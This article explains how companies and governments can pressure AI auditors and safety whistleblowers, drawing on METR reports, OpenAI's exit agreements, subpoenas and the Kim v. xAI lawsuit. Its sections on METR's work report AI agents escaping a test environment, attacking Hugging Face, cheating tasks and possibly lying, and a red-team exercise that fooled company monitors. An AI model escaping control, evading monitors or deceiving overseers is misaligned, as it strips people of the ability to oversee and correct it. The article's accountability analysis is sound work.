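# Protecting AI auditors and safety incident reporters from coercion by governments and companies

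## Who checks AI companies, and why would anyone put pressure on them?

Two groups supply most of the independent evidence about whether advanced AI is safe. AI auditors are people or organizations outside a developer who check its AI systems or safety practices. Incident reporters are current or former employees, contractors or other insiders who report a safety incident or a danger. Their findings can delay a product, support a lawsuit or embarrass a government, so companies and governments sometimes have reason to change, delay or suppress them. Pressure can include loss of access, dismissal, lawsuits, travel restrictions and arrest. Some of these are documented in the AI industry, some only in other fields, and some remain hypothetical.

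The subject became more important in 2026. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In September, the heads of the leading American AI companies signed an accord at the White House. They pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to KPBS's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). The pledge is voluntary, and no regulation came with it.

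### What auditors can see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, based on "deep, secure access to non-public information". A member of the public can question a released model and read what the company chooses to publish. An auditor with good access can also interview staff and examine the model's internal workings, the training process, how computing power is divided, and the records of who decided what. Someone who only tests models is usually called an evaluator, and the company being audited is the auditee.

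The best-known evaluator is METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their AI agents. It runs on donations and takes no money from AI companies, though it does use free model access and tokens (the units used to meter model use). It also has ties to governments, with some funding from the UK's AI Security Institute and a contract with the European AI Office. Most of its model tests depend on the developer's cooperation. Of the fifteen model evaluations in METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control*, three had no company involvement, and all three concerned Chinese models. Evaluators don't need a company's permission for such work, but they can examine only what the company has already released.

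Apollo Research, another evaluator, looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of unintended goals. Its paper *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. The paper proposes embedded assessments, audits in which outside assessors work inside the developer for a period. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements for such assessments with METR, Apollo and two other research labs, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo's team of six has four months, with access to unreleased models, versions saved partway through training, training data and records of behavior that OpenAI's monitors flagged.

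Governments run their own evaluators. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, for example, charts how models perform on hacking tasks from novice to expert level, and on simplified versions of self-replication. Public ownership does not by itself make an institute independent. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three joint exercises by the international network of such institutes and found that those leading each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute wrote test tasks on fraud and phishing, but the paper found no record of it running a model. The paper calls an evaluation independent only if the evaluators can use their own judgement and communicate their findings without undue influence from the developer or whoever supplies the computers, access and money.

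### What insiders can see

Employees know things that assessors don't. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out that none of OpenAI's four embedded assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages. Employees "tell you what you're missing", she said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An engineer may know that a team skipped a test or that a manager overruled an objection, even if no document records it.

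Auditors can make comparisons, take measurements and publish their methods, but they need to know where to look. Insiders know this, but they often see only one part of the company and may be unable to prove a claim without disclosing material that belongs to their employer. Evidence from either group is therefore more useful when the other can speak freely.

### How a finding reaches the public, and where it can stop

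This example applies the actual terms of Apollo's agreement with OpenAI to a hypothetical finding that training rewarded a model for hiding its actions from a monitor. In this example, the evidence is in OpenAI's records.

Assessors need access to a company's systems and records to find problems. OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of an assessor's team, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The agreed scope determines which models and records the work covers, so assessors don't see a training run outside it. Even within the scope, OpenAI can withhold information on grounds of technical infeasibility, security risk or intellectual property protection.

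An assessor who notices a pattern in the records may want an engineer to explain it, but OpenAI selects the staff whom Apollo may interview, though it says assessors can ask to speak to others. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the assessors, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Incident reporters who would rather tip off an assessor than confront a manager therefore cannot do so quietly.

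An AI company can limit what its evaluators publish. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the terms Apollo announced for its agreement with OpenAI. Apollo cannot publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may also request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo may tell readers that OpenAI declined to attest and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. The agreement was less firm in the pilot behind METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, where any of the four participating companies could have withdrawn silently partway through.

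Even when evaluators report a finding, it may change nothing. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work "may not amount to much" if findings carry little weight in the developer's decisions. Evaluators also depend on companies to invite them back. Former METR researcher Lawrence Chan says in Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that companies grant access voluntarily and "as a result, you have to stay on their good side."

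Publication is still possible despite these gates. In May 2026, METR (2026) published a review finding that part of an Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its own conclusion. A company could use the gates to stop a finding, but their existence doesn't show that it did.

An insider reports a finding by a shorter route but is more exposed to pressure. An engineer tells a manager or a safety team and, if nothing happens, decides whether to go to the board, a regulator, an auditor or the press. The manager can shelve the report on the first day. Later the company can dismiss the engineer or cut off access to the records that would prove the point. Insiders normally have no equivalent of Apollo's right to announce that the company refused to confirm something.

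A government has no formal role in a private contract between a developer and an evaluator, so it would have to put pressure on the company or the people involved. When the government's own institute does the testing, the government employs the testers and can presumably withhold their results itself.

### What silence is worth

A bad finding can stop a company from releasing a model. Developers repeatedly test and fix a model before deciding whether to release it, and sometimes they decide not to. OpenAI cancelled a model called Astra 6.1 because it was unreliable and frequently ignored instructions, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*. OpenAI made that judgement itself, but if an outsider publicly reaches the same judgement a week before a launch, the company loses control of the timing.

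The timing of a report also matters to investors. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* noted that a METR report that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier appeared on November 5, 2026, when the company was planning to list its shares later that month. Contracts could also come to depend on audits. Brundage and colleagues want governments to write audit requirements into their purchasing rules, with especially strong ones for health and defense. Under such rules, a company that failed an audit would lose a sale. Investigators and plaintiffs also look for dated documents showing that a company knew of a danger, and the US Federal Trade Commission has opened an industry-wide investigation of AI companies.

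AI companies can also benefit from being open about risks. Experts quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound alarm on AI safety* (2026) thought that the companies' public warnings could strengthen their political influence and their appeal to investors. A developer may therefore sincerely want auditors but still want a particular finding softened, so it is more likely to be tempted to shape audits than to refuse them.

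Governments can have military, diplomatic and political reasons to put pressure on AI auditors. A state that relies on an AI system in its armed forces has reason to hide the system's faults from its adversaries, and that reason is partly legitimate. Evidence that a country's leading AI company lost control of its agents would weaken the government's position in talks with rivals, and might be evidence of a breach under a future treaty. Political reasons can be enough on their own. President Trump has dismissed talk of AI's risks to humanity as a "hoax" designed to help China, so an auditor who documents such a risk contradicts the president. None of this shows that any government has acted against an AI auditor for these reasons.

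### Coercion, retaliation and legitimate self-defense

Coercion means threatening or inflicting harm to change, delay or suppress a finding or report. Retaliation means inflicting harm because someone made a report. A single act can be both, as when a company dismisses one engineer for speaking up and the rest of the team learns that they could be dismissed too.

Many actions that hurt an auditor or a reporter are not coercion. Companies have real secrets, and auditors accept the need to protect them. METR (2026), for example, sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality and discusses unreleased models only by codename. Prosecuting an employee who copied a model to sell it to a competitor punishes theft and doesn't suppress a finding. A company may also dispute a bad audit. Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditees a structured chance to correct factual errors, with safeguards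 against undue influence on the conclusions.

Redaction can come close to coercion. Anthropic removed a good deal from METR's November report. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said the details were commercially sensitive and could give others "a roadmap" for going faster. He accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. The public lost information, but a redaction under terms that both sides accepted is not coercion as defined above, because it doesn't threaten the auditor. It would become coercion if the company threatened to end the relationship unless the auditor accepted the redaction.

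An auditor that depends on a company for money can be swayed without any threat. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts, and ignored signs of fraud. A similar problem could arise in AI. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group. This conflict of interest is a reason to treat the results with caution, but it is not coercion.

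To sort the cases, three questions help. They are this reference's own working test and have no legal force.

1. Does the cost depend on the content of the finding? The comparison to make is with what the company or government would have done had the same person, by the same methods, reached a flattering result. Content here means the verdict. Removing a recipe for a weapon from a report responds to its content too, but would happen whatever the verdict.
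2. Is the cost proportionate to the harm or breach that supposedly justifies it?
3. Can an independent body, one that neither side controls, see the evidence and review the decision?

A penalty that depends on the verdict is coercion or retaliation even when it is small. Whether the penalty is proportionate and open to review matters most when the motive is disputed, as it usually is. Whoever imposes an excessive penalty that nobody can review should have to explain it, although the penalty alone does not prove a bad motive. In March, METR (2026) used related criteria to judge Anthropic's redactions to a risk report, including whether the stated reasons held up and whether the redactions reasonably balanced the company's interests against the public's.

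In a hypothetical case, an evaluator finds that a new model can carry out most of a cyberattack unaided. The developer asks her to lower the rating from "high" to "moderate", offers no factual correction and mentions that access for next year is under discussion. She refuses. Within a week her organization loses all access, for "capacity reasons", while evaluators with milder findings keep theirs. She has broken no rule that could justify the cutoff, and the contract provides no appeal, so nobody can review it. The remark about next year's access is coercion, and the cutoff is retaliation for the rating she refused to lower.

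Another invented case is much harder. An engineer discovers that his team switched off a safety monitor during a training run. He reports it internally, hears nothing for two weeks, and then sends the logs to an outside evaluator who has signed a confidentiality agreement with the company but has no clearance for that project. The logs also reveal an unreleased training method. The company dismisses him and says it would dismiss anyone who sent out such a file. The dismissal looks like retaliation if a colleague who once sent an equally sensitive file to a co-author got only a warning, but like a harsh rule evenly applied if the company dismissed that colleague too. The evaluator's duty of confidentiality also matters to proportionality, because it reduces the damage, though not to zero. A court would need to see both the logs and the company's record in earlier cases to settle the matter.

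In October 2026 OpenAI said it had dismissed three researchers for mishandling sensitive information in work that involved an outside evaluator. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* reported that the company denied the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns, while the researchers warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking. OpenAI also said it had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers' own letter described, and that it generally keeps employment matters private. Outsiders therefore lack the comparison they would need to tell whether the researchers were dismissed for raising safety concerns.

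### Four combinations

A company or a government may put pressure on an auditor or an insider. The table gives examples of what a company or a government could do, which are possibilities and not necessarily documented cases in AI.

| | Outside auditor | Insider who reports |
|---|---|---|
| **Company** | Ends access, withholds payment, sues over a published finding | Dismisses, sues for breach of confidentiality, damages job prospects |
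| **Government** | Refuses a visa, withdraws funding, detains at a border | Revokes a security clearance, prosecutes for disclosing secrets |

In every cell, the target can also be pressured through an associate, meaning a relative, colleague or close contact. The rows differ most in whether the target can get an independent review. An auditor or employee in a dispute with a company can in principle take it to a court that the company does not control. In a dispute with a government, the court, the prosecutor and the border officer may all belong to the same state.

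## How can a company put pressure on an outside auditor?

An AI company controls nearly everything an auditor needs to see, so it can weaken an audit without threatening anyone. It can refuse or limit access, remove passages from the report, withdraw from an audit it joined voluntarily, or stop offering the auditor work. The most forceful step it can take is to sue. The best evidence on the milder steps comes from two 2026 reports in which METR described the terms companies gave it and acknowledged that its need for good relations with them had affected its judgement.

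In May, METR published the *Frontier Risk Report*, a pilot assessment in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. METR assessed whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a set of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It concluded that the agents of February and March 2026 plausibly could start a small one, but could not make it very hard to shut down. In August, METR published *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), on the attack on Hugging Face.

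### Refusing or narrowing access

Companies mostly grant auditors access voluntarily, so they can refuse it without giving a reason, and the public may never learn that anyone asked. Narrow access is harder to notice than a refusal because the auditor still produces a report.

METR's early work shows how limited an outside evaluator's access could be. Its team, then part of the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, tested OpenAI's GPT-4 before its 2023 release. OpenAI provided several early versions but not the final one, which had improvements relevant to the abilities being tested. The team also could not fine-tune the model (train it further on particular tasks), which might have revealed abilities that ordinary questioning missed. METR later asked people not to say that it had "audited" GPT-4 or Anthropic's Claude, because it had worked under a nondisclosure agreement, had no right to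 share its findings outside the companies, and had not been formally expected to influence a release.

The four companies in the 2026 pilot gave METR far more access. Each let METR use its most capable internal model and read the model's raw chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering. They also shared non-public information about what the model could do, how the company used and monitored AI internally, and how fast it was progressing. In a separate exercise described in METR's *Progress Report* (2026), a METR researcher spent weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving model. The researcher disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort, though METR added that the monitors would have caught the attempt almost at once if they had also covered the researcher's notes. METR published the result even though it was probably unwelcome to Anthropic.

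OpenAI's terms for the Hugging Face investigation allowed depth in places but kept the scope narrow. Two METR staff members and a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, worked at OpenAI for six days in all. OpenAI set the period they could examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions about which models took part, what instructions they had, what they did and why, and whether they cooperated or hid their actions. The agreement left out how the behavior arose in training, whether it was part of a wider pattern, and how good OpenAI's safeguards and planned fixes were. The investigation did not cover the unauthorized message boards that agents had been using in training since May, or the agents' continued compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure after July 13.

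The investigators also couldn't question the unreleased research model that accounted for about 95% of the agents involved. OpenAI said that it had deactivated and encrypted the model and that its own researchers couldn't use it either. The team relied on GPT-5.6 Sol, the OpenAI model behind most of the remaining agents, to get through about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. METR found that Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading, and could not rule out that Sol had lied.

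Some of the details suggest that OpenAI was not obstructing the investigation. It chose the end date because the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face took place then, which matches Hugging Face's account of when it cut the agents off. Six of the seven questions resemble ones that METR had proposed for such investigations. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which was whether the test had contributed to the misbehavior. That was a fair question, though it might seem to shift the blame. The test's creators estimate that 30–40% of its targets are impossible to exploit in the intended way, and this pushed agents to look for ways to cheat.

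OpenAI also widened access when METR objected. It had planned a two-day visit and supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps in successive drafts, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which were in the first set. The team could then answer its seven questions much better than it could have in July, but it still had no mandate to answer the other questions.

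A company can also take away access that a researcher already has. The best-known case involves the Ad Observatory, a New York University project that studied political advertising on Facebook. Volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the ads they saw and Facebook's explanations of why they saw them. In October 2020 Facebook wrote to the researchers demanding that they stop collecting the data and delete what they had. They refused, and in August 2021 Facebook disabled their accounts, which also cut off their access to its archive of political ads and to CrowdTangle, its tool for tracking popular posts.

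Facebook said that the extension broke its rules against automated data collection and endangered users' privacy, and it cited its obligations under a privacy order from the US Federal Trade Commission. Within days Samuel Levine, the acting head of the commission's consumer protection bureau, wrote to Mark Zuckerberg that the order did not bar exceptions for good-faith research in the public interest. Facebook then accepted that the order had not required it to ban the researchers' accounts, but it did not restore them in response. The privacy concern may have been sincere, but the researchers could not appeal to anyone outside Facebook.

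### Redaction and approval

The strongest contractual power a company can have over an auditor's report is a veto. Under earlier arrangements, METR had to submit certain evaluation reports to companies for review and approval. In the May 2026 pilot, METR no longer needed the companies' approval to publish its public report. Companies received a courtesy draft a week before publication, and METR made minor edits for accuracy or to add information.

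The companies controlled much of the material that went into METR's report. METR first wrote a private report for each company, and the company then decided which non-public information about itself METR could disclose and which had to be removed or anonymized. METR told readers about a removal only when it judged the missing information highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, and it acknowledged that this judgment was subjective. A number of details that supported its main claims were removed without a note. METR stated at the top of the report that, except where noted, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers cannot count the removals or check whether they distorted the result, so they have to take METR's word that they did not.

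OpenAI had similar powers over the Hugging Face report. It agreed at the outset that the investigators could describe the general scope and terms of their work, but it could redact any other non-public information. The private version quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning. Citing intellectual property, OpenAI allowed only thirty in the public version, and METR paraphrased others and marked the paraphrases. OpenAI also removed some context about how the main model was trained and used. The investigation's scope already excluded how the behavior originated in training, so this removal left readers with slightly less information about the model's training.

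OpenAI's comments covered more than secrets. In response to them, METR made corrections and changed the report's "structure, emphasis, clarity, and tone". Any author might do the same after a good review, and a company that knows its own systems will catch real mistakes. But changes to tone and emphasis can also weaken a finding without making any fact in it false. Only someone with the successive drafts could tell whether that happened here.

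A company can keep evidence from readers without redacting anything, by leaving it out of its report. For example, one section of an Anthropic risk report, on the danger that AI could automate AI research, relied heavily on unpublished material, including internal test suites and a survey of how staff used the model, and gave only summaries of the results. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR had received some of that material through other work with Anthropic, but did not assess whether Anthropic was right to leave it out. A reviewer in this position may have evidence that it cannot publish, so readers have to take its criticism and praise partly on trust.

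### Leaving without anyone knowing

In the May pilot, companies could withdraw without the public report mentioning that they had taken part, up until they approved the release of their non-public information. This option was powerful because METR wrote the private reports before the companies gave that approval, so a company could have read METR's assessment of its own agents, disliked it and left.

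The four named companies all stayed. There is no sign that a fifth joined and left, but outsiders can't check, because a silent exit would look the same as never having joined. When a voluntary audit lets companies leave silently, those with the worst results have the most reason to leave, so the published results may make the industry look better than it is.

The option to exit silently can influence an auditor even when no company uses it. An evaluator who has spent weeks on a company's models stands to lose that work, and perhaps a quarter of the report, if a harsh draft leads the company to withdraw. METR said it offered the silent exit partly because it relied on good working relationships. The offer may have been a reasonable concession to get four competitors into a process that had never existed before. METR described the pilot as not designed to provide robust accountability, and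 called for clearer standards in future about what companies must disclose to the assessor and to the public.

### Payment and future work

METR avoids the most obvious financial pressure. It took no fee for the Hugging Face investigation, and it says it cannot accept donations made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. It did accept free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at roughly $400,000 over the six days. OpenAI also raised the limit on how fast the team could run them from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. Free model use doesn't pay anyone's salary, but without it three people could not have analyzed an incident of this size in the time they had, so METR depended on the company it was investigating.

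Future access matters more than money to an organization like METR. If a company stops inviting an evaluator, the evaluator loses the material for its next report, and its donors may wonder what they are paying for. An auditor that depends on fees from the companies it checks would also lose its income. Pooled funding and firmer contracts could make auditors less dependent on these companies.

In May, METR was unusually frank about how depending on companies' goodwill had affected its work. It said that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and had tried not to invite striking comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety. In some cases it left out an unflattering claim that was "neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant" to its main assessment. METR listed these omissions among the effects of needing to stay on good terms, even though cutting weak and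 marginal claims is ordinary good editing. It would be worth knowing whether METR also cut equally weak claims that flattered the companies.

METR made a similar admission in the August report, though the motive was somewhat different. The investigators knew that a harsh report might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and METR said this influenced decisions during drafting, editing and redaction. The public has as much reason as METR to worry about this, because there may be no law forcing the next company to open its records. But a report softened for this reason is still less critical than it would have been. METR did not list the affected decisions, so outsiders cannot estimate how much they mattered. In both reports, it said it stood by its conclusions.

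An evaluator that depends on a company can still criticize it in public and be invited back. In its review of Anthropic's risk report, METR argued that the staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk because of its small sample, its coarse questions and their framing, and because METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. Anthropic did not shut METR out afterwards, and METR's report on the company's pace of development followed six months later, in November. This one case doesn't show how other companies would react to criticism, or how Anthropic would react to a finding that threatened a launch.

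The two reports document dependence, not proven coercion. METR reported no threats from any of the companies and praised the staff who helped it. However, an evaluator that depends on a company may hold back because it expects the company's displeasure, even if the company has said nothing. That can affect a finding in the same way a threat would, but the remedy is different. A ban on threats would not help in either case, while a right of access that the company could not withdraw would help a good deal.

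### Lawsuits and subpoenas

Going to court is a larger step, since it costs the company money and attracts attention. The other side also has to spend money, often a much larger share of what it has, and a defendant can win and still end up worse off. The most useful precedents for an AI auditor involve a social media watchdog and a group of nonprofits that campaigned on AI policy.

In July 2023 X Corp., the owner of the social network formerly called Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had published reports on hate speech on the platform. X said the reports had driven advertisers away and cost it tens of millions of dollars. It claimed that the center had broken X's terms of service by automatically collecting (scraping) posts, and had gained improper access to data held by Brandwatch, a social media analytics company. X did not sue for defamation, which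 would have required showing that the reports were false.

Judge Charles Breyer, of the federal district court in San Francisco, dismissed the case in March 2024. He relied largely on California's law against SLAPPs (strategic lawsuits against public participation), which lets courts dismiss weak claims that target protected speech early in a case. He concluded from the damages X sought that the case was "about punishing the Defendants for their speech". X wanted compensation for what advertisers did after reading the reports, which resulted from what the center said, not from how it gathered data. X appealed the dismissal.

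An AI company could just as easily use this method against an evaluator. Most AI companies' terms of use restrict how people may probe their models, so a company that disliked a finding could sue over the testing without disputing the finding itself. Breyer's ruling gives defendants in California a good defense, at least when the claimed losses come from publication. Courts elsewhere may rule differently, and the center still spent eight months defending itself. Safe harbors, which are promises not to sue over good-faith testing, would address the problem before a lawsuit begins.

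In 2025, OpenAI subpoenaed advocacy groups and other nonprofits that had taken positions on AI regulation or on OpenAI's plan to restructure itself. None of them received a subpoena for auditing OpenAI's models. A subpoena is a legal demand for evidence, and a party to a lawsuit can send one to people who are not being sued. OpenAI issued these subpoenas as part of Elon Musk's lawsuit against it over its governance and original nonprofit mission.

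At least seven nonprofits disclosed that they had received subpoenas from OpenAI, according to The Verge's October 2025 report *These nonprofits lobbied to regulate OpenAI*. They included the San Francisco Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the campaign group Ekō, and Encode, an AI policy nonprofit with three full-time employees. Encode had filed a brief supporting some of Elon Musk's arguments in his lawsuit against OpenAI. It had also worked on SB 53, a California bill that requires developers of advanced AI to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state.

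In August 2025, a sheriff's deputy delivered the subpoena to Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, as he and his wife sat down to dinner. Encode received one too. Goldman (2025), in *A 3-person policy nonprofit that worked on California’s AI safety law*, reported that Calvin waited to speak out until the governor had signed the bill, because he didn't want the dispute to distract from it. He accused OpenAI of using the Musk case as a pretext to intimidate its critics, and called the episode the most stressful period of his professional life.

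The exact demands are public because Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, posted them in the company's defense. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI #15*, a hostile commentary, reproduces the nine requests. Most concern possible links to Musk, or to Meta and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, but others are much broader. In one, OpenAI asked for every source of Encode's funding, with amounts and dates. In another, it asked for all documents and communications about OpenAI's governance or any change to it. The seventh request was for all documents and communications "concerning SB 53 or its potential impact on OpenAI", including but not limited to contacts with Musk.

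Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, received a similar subpoena at his home in Oklahoma, and his organization received one too. He said that neither had any part in Musk's case. He said OpenAI was in effect asking for a list of every journalist, congressional office, former employee and member of the public his group had talked to about the restructuring. The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas* notes that he linked the timing to the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who were about to decide on the restructuring. He suggested that OpenAI might have wanted to overwhelm his group with paperwork during those weeks.

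Kwon replied that this was ordinary evidence-gathering. He said Encode had chosen to involve itself in a lawsuit without fully disclosing who funded it, and OpenAI wanted to know whether a competitor was behind it. He said the Midas Project had also campaigned in support of Musk's opposition to the restructuring. Lawyers routinely start with broad requests for "all" documents and then negotiate them down. The deputy was working for the law firm's usual delivery service, which Kwon said had phoned Calvin beforehand to arrange a time. Kwon also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53. Ann O'Leary, a lawyer for OpenAI, told The Decoder that the aim was transparency about who funded the groups and whether their backers held shares in OpenAI's competitors.

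This defense has some force. Musk's lawsuit was real, OpenAI had reason to look for his allies, and Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Produce Testimony From Musk Case in Copyright Suits* (2026) mentions that OpenAI later defeated him at trial. Courts supervise such demands, and recipients can object. Encode objected and handed over nothing, and Calvin said that OpenAI never replied to the objection. Yet looking for Musk's allies doesn't explain why OpenAI wanted all of a small nonprofit's correspondence about a state bill. Calvin also said that a magistrate judge had criticized how OpenAI gathered evidence in the case more broadly. Even Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great", and that he was possibly risking his career by saying so. Although the breadth of the requests is documented, the claim that OpenAI meant to intimidate anyone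 remains an allegation.

The subpoenas burdened their recipients, whatever the motive. Johnston said that insurance brokers refused to cover the Midas Project after the press reported on the subpoena. "If you wanted to constrain an org's speech, intimidation would be one strategy," he said, according to Futurism, and making the organization uninsurable would be another. He said only that "maybe" this had happened to his group, and the explanation for the brokers' refusals is his own. It is still plausible, because an insurer considers the chance of legal bills regardless of who is in the right.

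An AI auditor would be more exposed than these groups in two ways. Developers may require an auditor to carry liability insurance before giving it access, so an auditor that lost its insurance could lose its other clients too. An auditor's files may also hold drafts, test results and notes of conversations with a company's staff. A demand for all communications about a company is mostly a burden for an advocacy group, but for an auditor it could also reveal which of the company's employees had talked.

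## What has happened to AI company staff who raised safety concerns?

An AI company has more power over its own engineers than over an auditor, because it pays their salaries and often controls much of their wealth. The best-known disputes concern contracts that OpenAI used to keep departing staff quiet, and dismissals at OpenAI and xAI. OpenAI admitted the main facts about the contracts. Accounts of why the staff were dismissed conflict or come from one side only, and public reports mention no court ruling on any of the dismissals.

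### OpenAI's exit agreements

Staff at AI companies take much of their pay as equity, a stake in the company that "vests", or becomes theirs, in stages over several years. People who resign normally expect to keep their vested equity, but until May 2024 OpenAI's staff could not be sure of this. The company asked departing employees to sign an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which barred them from ever criticizing OpenAI, and the agreement also forbade them to reveal that the clause existed. OpenAI's documents allowed it to cancel the vested equity of anyone who refused to sign. It could also exclude them from the occasional sales in which staff turned equity into cash. OpenAI's shares did not trade on any exchange, so equity was worth little to anyone who couldn't take part in those sales.

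Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign. By refusing, he risked nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026), an opinion article arguing for stronger legal protection. He estimated that the equity was about 85% of his family's net worth.

The news site Vox reported on the agreements in May 2024. Within a day or so, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and never would. He said he was embarrassed and had not known about the provision that allowed it, but Vox then published company documents with his signature that gave the company this power. Later that month, OpenAI told former employees that it would not cancel their equity. It also released them from the non-disparagement clause, unless the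 company had also promised not to disparage them.

This is the best-documented case of coercion of AI company staff. The papers linked the loss of money to a refusal to promise silence, so nobody has to infer a motive from circumstances. Many employers pay departing staff extra in return for such a promise, but OpenAI was threatening to take money that people had already earned. The threat could work on those who signed without OpenAI carrying it out. The clause covered all criticism, so it doesn't show that OpenAI singled out safety concerns, but a former employee who warned about a dangerous model would still have broken it.

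According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI changed course because of press coverage, while the law offered Kokotajlo little protection. If he had signed as other departing employees did, he could not lawfully have told a reporter that the clause existed.

### The "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements "block us from voicing our concerns". Ordinary whistleblower laws did not help much because they mostly protect people who report lawbreaking, and many of the risks that worried the signatories were not illegal.

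The letter asked AI companies for four commitments:

1. Not to make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, and not to punish such criticism by withholding vested pay.
2. To set up an anonymous way for current and former staff to take concerns to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise.
3. To let staff raise concerns openly, provided they protect trade secrets.
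4. Not to retaliate against people who publish confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The first demand was that the whole industry give up what OpenAI had just given up. The fourth was harder for companies to accept. An employee may be wrong that the internal route has failed, or wrong about the danger, and a company cannot take back a trade secret once it is published. But without such an exception, a company could stop a warning by not answering it. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee. Six of the thirteen signatories withheld their names, including all four who then worked at OpenAI.

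### Devin Kim's lawsuit against xAI

Devin Kim, an engineer, joined Elon Musk's company xAI in April 2024, when it had about thirty employees. He built tools for training and testing its chatbot, Grok. xAI dismissed him in September 2025, and on June 9, 2026 he sued xAI and its new owner, SpaceX, in a California state court. His lawyers, Sanford Heisler Sharp McKnight, set out his allegations, which he still has to prove, in *Complaint Kim v. xAI and SpaceX* (2026).

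Kim alleges that he began to press the company on safety in December 2024, after xAI released an image generator. He told Jimmy Ba, his supervisor and an xAI co-founder, and Dan Hendrycks, the company's safety adviser, that safety work had too few people and too little support. In January 2025 he warned that Grok might give usable instructions for making bombs or biological weapons. In July he proposed testing more strictly for biological risks and training Grok to refuse dangerous questions. He alleges that Ba called AI safety "useless" and said "AI will kill us all anyway".

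From June 2025, Kim also studied political and racial bias in Grok with Hendrycks. On July 8, Grok posted antisemitic messages on X and called itself "MechaHitler". Kim then moved to the safety team full time. In August, he sent the legal department a written report that Grok discriminated against certain racial groups, and Ba received a copy. Kim later presented the findings to Musk.

On Friday, September 12, Kim updated Musk on the project. According to Kim, Musk said that he had asked Ba to name a single scoring guide that xAI used to evaluate its models, and that Ba could not. Kim and Hendrycks planned a demonstration for company leaders the following week. On Monday evening, Ba took Kim to an interview room, told him the safety project was "not working out" and dismissed him. Kim phoned Hendrycks, who objected, and Ba had Kim end the call. A human resources employee took Kim's laptop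 and escorted him out. Later that night, Hendrycks told Kim that he had argued with Ba again and that Ba kept changing his reason for the dismissal. Kim wrote to Musk asking for his job back and got no reply.

Kim makes five claims under California law. Two rest on sections 1102.5(b) and 98.6(a) of the state's Labor Code, which bar employers from punishing staff for reporting what they reasonably believe to be a breach of the law. The third is that xAI dismissed him in violation of public policy, and the fourth is that the retaliation was an unlawful business practice under the state's Unfair Competition Law. The fifth is that xAI broke the duty of good faith implied in his employment contract by dismissing him partly to stop his equity from vesting. He wants a jury trial, compensation for lost pay and distress, and punitive damages.

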